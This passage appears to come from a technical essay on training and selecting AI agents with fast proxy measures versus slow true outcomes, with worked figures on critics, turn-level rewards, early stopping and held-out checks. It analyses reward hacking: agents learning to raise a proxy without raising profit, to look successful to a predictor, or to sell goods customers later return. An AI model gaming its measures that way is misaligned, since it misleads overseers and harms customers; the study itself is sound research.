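By the earlier formula for choosing a top scorer, the gain per round is the expected highest score (1.87 standard deviations for 20 candidates) times the measure's correlation with the true outcome times the standard deviation of the variants' true annual profits. Suppose that standard deviation is $100. If the true outcome takes three months to arrive and the developer can measure it without error, each round gains 1.87 × 1 × $100 = $187, and four rounds gain $748 a year. A daily measure with a correlation of 0.3 gains only $56 per round, but 365 rounds gain about $20,500. Over 365 daily rounds, any constant correlation above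 0.011 would give a larger annual gain than the slow outcome.

The comparison favors the fast measure by assuming that the developer can produce and score 7,300 useful variants a year instead of 80. It also leaves out the luck in real profits, which favors the slow outcome. With five runs per variant and the shop's usual standard deviation of $2,000, measured profit correlates at only 0.11 with true profit, and four rounds would gain about $83. Although the slow outcome is the right thing to measure, a few noisy samples of it can rank candidates less accurately than a mediocre surrogate.

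The correlation is unlikely to stay at 0.3, because each round favours variants that raise the measure without raising profit. The table compares four possibilities with error-free quarterly selection, which gains $187 in the first 100 days and $748 in the first year.

| Correlation of the daily measure | Gain after 100 days | Gain after one year | Quarterly selection pulls ahead after |
|---|---|---|---|
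| Stays at 0.3 | $5,610 | $20,480 | never |
| Shrinks by 2% per round | $2,430 | $2,800 | 4 years |
| Shrinks by 10% per round | $560 | $560 | 1 year |
| Falls by 0.0015 per round, past zero | $4,220 | $1,840 | 13 months |

When the correlation shrinks towards zero, the daily measure eventually stops helping but does no harm. Using the slow outcome gives a larger gain within the first year only if the correlation shrinks by more than about 7.5% per round, halving every nine rounds. In the last row, the correlation becomes negative after 200 rounds. The gain peaks at about $5,640 and then falls, because the variants that score best on the daily measure now earn less than average. A developer who watched only the daily measure would miss this fall, because that measure improves steadily all year.

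### Critics and rewards for each turn

Reinforcement learning has a fast measure called the critic, a value estimate that the algorithm learns during training to predict the final reward from the current state. A decision gets credit if the prediction rises after it. With temporal-difference learning, the algorithm can update the model before the run ends, but any bias in the value estimate can bias the updates.

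Critics have a mixed record with language models. The 2026 essay claims that they do worse than simple comparisons between whole runs. It argues that more compute can reduce noise but not bias, so large models benefit more from noisy, unbiased feedback. Several research groups nevertheless returned to critics in 2026, partly because agents act in turns, each consisting of a search, a tool call or a reply. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in a critic's estimates within a run. That figure comes from a single training run of one search agent and doesn't show that the estimates were right. *VETTA* (2026) combines credit for whole turns with credit for individual tokens, and notes that a critic adds to the work of training.

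*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) rewards each turn without training a critic. Its agents search for documents to answer questions with short, known answers. After every tool call, the software calculates the probability that a frozen copy of the original model, given the run so far, assigns to the correct answer. The turn's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the remaining gap before the call to the gap after it. Halving the gap earns 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02. Added up over a run, these rewards depend only on where the agent started and finished, so pointless extra searches earn nothing. Because a search often helps only once the agent opens a page, the full method also looks a few calls ahead, which weakens this guarantee.

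Training combined these turn-level rewards with the usual reward for a correct final answer. Averaged over four benchmarks, a small model scored 34.0% with the turn-level rewards and 29.5% with GRPO alone, and a larger one scored 38.1% and 32.5%. The turn-level rewards did better in all eight comparisons, but the comparisons are not fully independent because each trained model was scored on all four benchmarks. The larger model also learned faster with the turn-level rewards, and after 160 updates it had passed the level that training on outcomes alone reached after 200.

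Giving the fast signal more weight helped only up to a point. On one benchmark, the small model's accuracy rose from 33.6% to 35.6% as the weight increased, then fell to 31.1% at the highest weight. With the longest look-ahead, accuracy was 28.9%, below the 30.0% from final rewards alone. Tao and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

These rewards provide more information per run, but they don't remove the wait for an outcome that nobody knows yet. The software can measure progress towards the correct answer only because the answer is known before the run starts. This is also true of replayed forecasting questions, but not of next year's inflation or a shop's profit.

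Predicting a run's outcome shortens the run. Gill and colleagues used their predictor, Precog-RM, to stop runs early during GRPO training and gave each stopped run its predicted outcome as the reward. They trained a small model on customer-service tasks for 50 updates, with three seeds per setting. Before training, the model passed 20.8% of the test tasks.

| Training method | Compute saved | Tasks passed (± standard deviation) |
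|---|---|---|
| All runs finish | – | 35.0% ± 3.6 |
| Cautious stopping, a quarter of runs always finish | 10.1% | 35.6% ± 2.1 |
| Cautious stopping, with example runs collected in advance | 47.3% | 31.9% ± 3.7 |
| Bolder stopping, with example runs collected in advance | 63.0% | 28.3% ± 3.4 |

Gill and colleagues describe the third row as comparable to ordinary training because the two results are within one standard deviation. But with three seeds, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +5 percentage points, so the saving may have come with a considerable drop in performance. The second row's result could be due to true outcomes protecting the training or to stopping that was more cautious than in most other settings. In two settings with the same threshold, the model passed 32.2% of tasks when a quarter of the runs always finished and 32.8% when any run could be stopped.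 Fifty updates may also be too few for an agent to learn to look successful to the predictor.

### Keeping slow outcomes for checks

One way to combine the two kinds of measure is to train on the fast one and use the slow outcome only as a check. The argument is that a slow outcome allows too few updates for training, and that training on the fast measure gradually weakens its link to the outcome, which evaluators can still detect if they have kept the outcome out of training.

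This works well in the selection model. Suppose the correlation falls past zero, and the developer saves a version of the agent every three months and tests it for the next three. The versions from days 91, 182 and 274 have gained $3,960, $5,590 and $4,880. By the end of the year, all three tests have finished and show that the day-182 version is the best. The checks can't prevent the decline, which begins five months before the results reveal it, but returning to the day-182 version keeps a gain of $5,590, compared with $1,840 from the daily measure alone and $748 from quarterly selection alone.

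This assumes that the tests are precise enough. The versions from days 182 and 274 differ by about $700, and detecting that gap with 80% power takes nearly 130 runs of each, given the usual random variation in the shop's results. Even a check that large can miss rare harms. If training has taught the agent a behavior that ruins one shop in 1,000, there is an 88% chance that none of the 130 shops will be ruined.

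A developer who makes many decisions from the same check also begins to train on it indirectly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N fixed candidates reveals at most log₂(N) bits about the check, or 3 bits for eight candidates. Even so, choosing the best-scoring of eight equally good agents overstates its score by 1.42 standard errors on average. Twenty successive yes-or-no decisions can reveal up to 20 bits, as much as choosing among about a million candidates, and in the worst case the final score would be almost five standard errors too high. The developer learns even more from seeing full scores, which the log₂(N) limit doesn't cover.

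How much this matters depends on whether the check uses new data. A fixed set of tasks or a single replayed market year, like a handful of fixed seeds, becomes less informative with every decision, while checks on new shops have fresh random variation each time. Selecting for true profit is also fine if true profit is the goal, and the danger is then any remaining difference between the check and the goal. For example, an agent selected on three months of profit might learn to raise it by selling goods that customers return in the fourth month.

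A slow outcome is somewhat protected against overuse, since a developer can check a three-month outcome only four times a year. Testing 100 versions at once removes that protection, because the developer can then get more than 6 bits of information from a single round of results.

A developer who uses slow outcomes only as checks misses the chance to improve the fast measure with them. Suppose the daily measure's correlation shrinks by 2% per round, and each quarter's outcomes allow the developer to refit it and restore the correlation to 0.3. The gain over a year would be about $9,400, compared with $2,800 without refitting. The $9,400 is an upper limit because the outcomes come from agents that are already three months old and may not show the newest tricks. Results used for refitting are also no longer an independent check on the refitted measure, but the developer can split the runs at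 random, refit on one half and keep the other half unseen. With 130 runs of each version, using only the unseen half would raise the smallest drop the developer could reliably detect from $700 to about $1,000.
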